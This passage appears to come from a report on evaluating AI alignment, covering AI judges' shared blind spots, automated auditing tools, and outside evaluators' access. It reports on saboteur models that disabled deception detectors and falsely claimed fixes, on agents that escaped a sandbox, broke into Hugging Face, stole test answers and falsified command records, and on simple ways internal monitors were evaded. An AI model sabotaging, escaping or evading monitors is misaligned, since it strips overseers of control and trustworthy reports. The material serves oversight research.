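Now suppose that 5% of faults are of a kind neither judge can recognise. Each judge still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining faults. Even if their mistakes on those are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is

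0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

If AI judges share a blind spot covering 5% of faults, adding more of them would never bring the share of missed faults below 5%. If their errors were independent, ten judges that each missed 10% of faults would together miss only one fault in ten billion.

Training makes a blind spot that both judges share more dangerous. If developers keep correcting the agent until both judges approve, nearly all the remaining faults will be ones neither judge can detect. The same selection effect can make a reviewer's approval misleading.

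Two AI judges with the same fault will agree with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement mechanics relied on to solve a similar problem in the nineteenth century. The mechanics needed flat metal plates but had no flat plate to copy, so they ground three plates against one another in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other has a matching hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if every one is flat, because two plates that bulge in the same way don't fit.

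There is some evidence that models share, or at least favour, their own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI compared models with its own staff in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with this bias could be too generous to a copy of itself. Using another company's model might help, but two companies can train their models on much of the same text. Some faults are also hard to see, so even judges with nothing in common may miss the same ones.

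An evaluator can estimate how much two AI judges' blind spots overlap without trusting either judge. She plants 1,000 faults and counts how many each judge misses. If each misses 100 and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about ten of the same faults. If they both miss the same 53, the judges share a weakness, and she can examine those 53 to identify it. She still won't find blind spots that she shares with the judges, because she won't think to plant those faults.

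### What AI auditors find

An AI auditor has to decide what to investigate as well as give a verdict. Anthropic researchers built three such agents, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). They automated audits because human investigators might not keep up with the number of new models, and because an AI agent, unlike a person, can play the same auditing game many times, which lets researchers measure whether a particular tool helps.

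The first agent played the blind auditing game that Anthropic had earlier given to human teams. It found the model's concealed aim in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were essential. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

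The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

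In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that other researchers can use for this sort of audit. Anthropic's *Petri open source auditing* describes how it works:

1. Petri starts with a written instruction that describes a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model talks to the model under test. It can invent tools for that model and make up their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
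3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour.

Anthropic found deception and other problems when it first tried Petri on 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. A version released in January 2026 added 70 situations and measures to make tests harder for models to recognise.

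In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, so Anthropic no longer controls a test that its own models have to pass. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the new version separates the auditor model from the model under test, so that researchers can adjust each independently. But if a Claude model is still the auditor or judge when the tested model is also a Claude, they may share blind spots regardless of who maintains the software.

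### A saboteur hunt with a human in charge

Treutlein and colleagues tested a version of Petri on the threat they had described, a Claude model that sabotages Anthropic from within. They trained three saboteurs and added two harmless models for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs, one saboteur made the parts that detect deception return nothing and reported that it had fixed the program. The researchers didn't train the saboteurs to avoid detection in an audit.

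Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Without Bowman, the automated audit would have flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The AI models that read individual transcripts had almost always noticed the sabotage, but the overall report left it out. The average scores hid it too, because all five models often misbehaved in other ways. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is still only about 2.1. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

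In this experiment, the AI judges could see the evidence, but the audit needed a person to recognise its importance. Better transcript summaries might fix that. Treutlein and colleagues also think the automated audit would have caught the saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude models Anthropic releases. But saboteurs that tried to hide could have been much harder to catch. Even one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report when the auditor asked it to act as a monitor, a job similar to an AI judge's.

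The AI investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues tested also underused helpful tools, often using one only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. This is one reason why a tool that revealed good evidence on its own did not always help in an audit.

### Training an auditor

Training can improve auditors, but it requires a way to reward good audits. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for finding behaviour that a judge considered worrying, then for finding a behaviour they had planted. Between them, the two rewards led auditors to manufacture alarming findings and to announce conclusions they hadn't established. An evaluator who relied on such an auditor could reject an aligned system because of evidence the auditor had created.

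Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The trained Haiku was also useful on Sheshadri and colleagues' models, whose hidden behaviours came from training. This made them harder to audit than the models in Rosu and Wang's own exercises, where the behaviours came from written instructions.

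This is evidence against the idea that a judge has to be as intelligent as the system it judges, since a smaller model caught up with a larger one by learning to audit. But the training relied on another AI judge to pick the better investigation. The evaluator has to make sure that this judge rewards accurate findings, and planted behaviours help because she knows what the auditor should have found.

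### Handing over alignment research

AI systems might eventually do alignment research, including research on how to check AI systems. Carlsmith thinks this is important because AI may speed up the development of more capable systems, and human alignment researchers could then be too slow. He wants AI systems that match the best human researchers, a more modest aim than superintelligence. The difficulty is judging whether these systems' research is good.

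People usually check both a human colleague's research and the process that produced it. A researcher who reads a colleague's proof has some reason to believe that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. There may be less reason to believe this about an AI system, so people may have to examine its work more carefully than the same work from a person.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. They can judge some research by a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In ordinary science they have to interpret experiments, but further experiments can settle many disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often still disagree afterwards. Carlsmith considers this kind the hardest to evaluate, and it includes some alignment research, such as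 describing new ways a system could fail and planning for systems that don't exist yet.

Some researchers hope to move more alignment work into the first group. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) suggests that progress could be measured by how often auditors find planted behaviours. Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which can't be compared with the old ones on a single scale. Both views could be right, because a success rate can show which of two auditing tools finds more of the known faults, but not whether researchers have thought of the right faults.

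Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and then using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. For example, people who can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3 could train a system on problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it at difficulty 3. A critic replied that the system might instead have learned to write answers that look right to people, which is the same problem as the direct translator and the human simulator. Such a system would pass at the first two levels, where good answers and convincing answers are mostly the same, and fail at the third.

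Another critic thinks that ordinary science relies on conceptual work more than Carlsmith's three groups suggest. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the two experiments would only have reproduced both numbers. Someone had to suspect that one experiment was measuring something else, perhaps how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith answered that people could test this idea once an AI system had suggested it. The critic replied that nobody could verify that the system hadn't left out something important.

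Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies want AI to do reliable work in many other sciences. But companies can often wait for results. One critic imagined giving an AI system $100,000 and promising to reward it if it made $1 billion and a year of checking found no crimes or other tricks. The owner wouldn't need to understand the system's business plan. With alignment research, the result that matters may be whether a powerful system turns against people, and once it does, it could be too late to withhold the reward.

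AI agents are already good at some of this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions, and so had unusually relevant knowledge, rejected both results. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, and models have improved since July, but the experiment suggests that being able to run a study is different from being able to tell whether it answers the question.

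Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without first needing major conceptual advances that they can't test. But he accepts that deciding whether such a system is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk. An AI system can run the tests, but its opinion about whether those tests are enough is among the hardest things for people to check.

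### Delegation and trust

Some people think an AI judge shouldn't have to be verified before anyone delegates work to it, since scientists constantly depend on results they have no time to reproduce. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can trust one another because they are accountable for what they publish. On her view, people can't trust an AI system in this way, because nobody can hold it responsible. They can rely on it only as far as the evidence of its reliability allows.

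One reply is that delegation requires some of the effects of accountability, but not a morally responsible judge. The judge must handle cases that its instructions don't settle, do so predictably, and accept correction when it makes a mistake. The first condition matters when checking for sabotage, for example. If a coding agent deletes a slow test that its user never looks at, the written definition of sabotage may not settle whether this counts. The judge then has to interpret the definition before it can judge the agent, and there is no answer key for that interpretation.

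This argument is right that people can delegate work to a judge without proof that it is aligned, as they do with accountants and doctors. But someone still has to check whether the judge meets the conditions. A judge that is predictable in tests may be unpredictable elsewhere, and its owners can correct only the mistakes they notice. The argument's defender accepts that evaluation awareness undermines the last condition, because if a judge behaves better when it recognises a test, the test won't show its owners the errors they need to correct.

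## How much of the builder's access do outside evaluators need?

An outside group needs a company's cooperation to judge a model the company has already trained, but it doesn't need hundreds of millions of dollars. The company can let the group do anything from chat with the model to work in the company's office. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs, which was all that most of them had. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information about a model's training and use, including the results of the company's own tests.

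Their argument is stronger now that models often recognise tests. In 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrote about being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Yet most outside evaluations still consist of testing a model through an external interface before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

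The table shows what each level of access would let an evaluator find out about the coding agent. Each level includes the ones above it.

| Access | What she can establish | What she still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | That the agent commits sabotage, if she catches it, or a limit on how often it does so in tasks like her tests | Whether it behaved well because it recognised the tests |
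| Weights and internal activity | Whether it silently recognised a test, and whether steering or retraining brings out hidden behaviour | Whether its training rewarded that behaviour |
| Training data, rewards and checkpoints | Whether training rewarded sabotage, and when the behaviour first appeared | What the company lets the agent do internally, and who is watching |
| Presence inside the company | Whether monitors cover the agents actually running, and whether staff act on alarms | How the agent would act in situations that nobody has observed or can safely create |

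The auditing games described earlier support giving evaluators access to more than a model's outputs, though they don't separate the benefit of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. The case for placing evaluators inside the company is based mostly on events in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. It ran the tests in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its test environment had been exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages since May. In July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

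*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together on a message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

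Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack. The research model did most of the damage, and evaluators who see only models about to be released would never have tested it. Apollo had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, but the attack also depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring, which a test of the model alone doesn't examine. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these hacking tests.

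Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work inside AI companies, but the incident does support the conclusion. The incident also shows that access isn't enough. OpenAI's own staff had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

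An outsider whose job is to look for such weaknesses may do better. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring of internal agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and changing a single setting removed the label. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The employee also found that the monitors missed helper agents started by other agents, and that simple tricks fooled the monitors even after a warning about the attack. Finding these serious faults required access to Anthropic's systems, but not the money or equipment to train a leading model.

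OpenAI gave outside investigators limited access after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research produced *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, but they couldn't question the research model or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to study, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from their report.

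### A safety case that outsiders can attack

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so an outsider has more to examine than a company's bare assertion. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

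Apollo now proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's claims one at a time. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. It sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
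2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

To check the first claim for the coding agent, an evaluator could randomly sample its training tasks and see whether the agent could earn a reward by switching off a monitor. She would also need checkpoints saved during training, because a tendency to scheme can grow and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its reasoning innocently. A developer's word is not enough, since Anthropic acknowledges that it has not measured how well its screening of training tasks works and that some problematic tasks got through.

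The second claim requires good tests and enough time to run them. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra were too few. Automated tests can also miss a serious problem. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not reveal severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a model that had learned to seek rewards, although it was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

For the third claim, the evaluator needs complete and accurate records of what the agent did. The investigators at OpenAI estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. Some agents had also learned to falsify their command records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A developer with records like these could not show that its models had never attempted subversion, even if nobody had found an example.

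She can test the fourth claim by planting subversive reasoning and seeing whether the monitors flag it. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without access to an agent's reasoning and 80% with it. If the coding agent made one attempt at subversion, monitors with an 80% catch rate would still have a 20% chance of missing it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is good evidence only if the monitors would have caught an attempt.

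Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that each claim is false at 5%. The chance that all four are true could be as low as

1 − (4 × 0.05) = 80%.

She can raise this figure by focusing on the weakest claim. She doesn't need to write a better safety case. A single recorded attempt at subversion would refute the third claim.

But all four claims could be true of a dangerous agent, such as one that deletes a customer's database through carelessness, without trying to subvert anyone. An evaluator who challenges only the claims she receives could miss this danger, so she also has to ask what the developer left out. That takes some of the builder's knowledge of how systems fail, although experience of earlier accidents could supply part of it.

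### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
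| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

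Apollo and Transluce will get much more access than evaluators normally do. Apollo will have training checkpoints, records of changes to the training, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Transluce will be able to read models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

OpenAI also controls some of what the groups can publish. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

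Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that agreement, it couldn't have published its own tests of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its full findings, including those it can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company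 before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

The restrictions on conversation matter because some evidence exists only in what employees have noticed. An internal team had seen signs of the message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who heard about this in May could have asked for the relevant logs, but one who could speak only to approved colleagues might never have known to ask.

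It is too early to judge the programme by its results. Transluce's work was not due to start until early December, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI granted and which it refused, so readers will see what Transluce could not check.

### Evaluators who depend on the builder

Access makes an evaluator better informed, but it can make her more dependent on the company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets basic rules. AI companies should not own or govern the groups that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. The groups should also keep full editorial control.

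Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide it with access and computing credits. But OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work in its offices, and it decides whether they get any further access they request. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften her report if she hopes to be invited back.

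Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its assessment may still help OpenAI improve its models, but the public has less reason to treat it as independent.

Hiring only people with no ties to AI companies would exclude many qualified evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether alignment methods will work on more capable models may take expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers, and many people with that expertise have worked for the companies that build the models. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Because so few people are qualified, Charnock and colleagues reject a ban on anyone with past connections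 to a developer. They suggest that evaluators disclose their interests, rotate between companies and wait before accepting a job at a company they have assessed.

### What happened when Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers for much of the work of certifying aircraft. It authorises some of their employees to check on its behalf that a design meets its rules. These employees have the builder's knowledge and access, so the FAA doesn't have to duplicate the manufacturer's engineering department. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

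Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

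Those employees had enough access and expertise. But Boeing paid their wages, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported potential "undue pressure". After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work and barred managers from interfering with them.

Flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation alone doesn't make an industry unsafe. But the agency also had detailed rules and decades of accident investigations to guide its delegates. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an AI system is aligned. An AI evaluator therefore has to rely more on her own judgement, and pressure from the company could do more damage.

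OpenAI's assessors are more independent than Boeing's employees were, because they work for other organisations and can publicly describe the limits on their work. But the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, while nothing in the published terms lets any of the four groups stop OpenAI from using or releasing a model.
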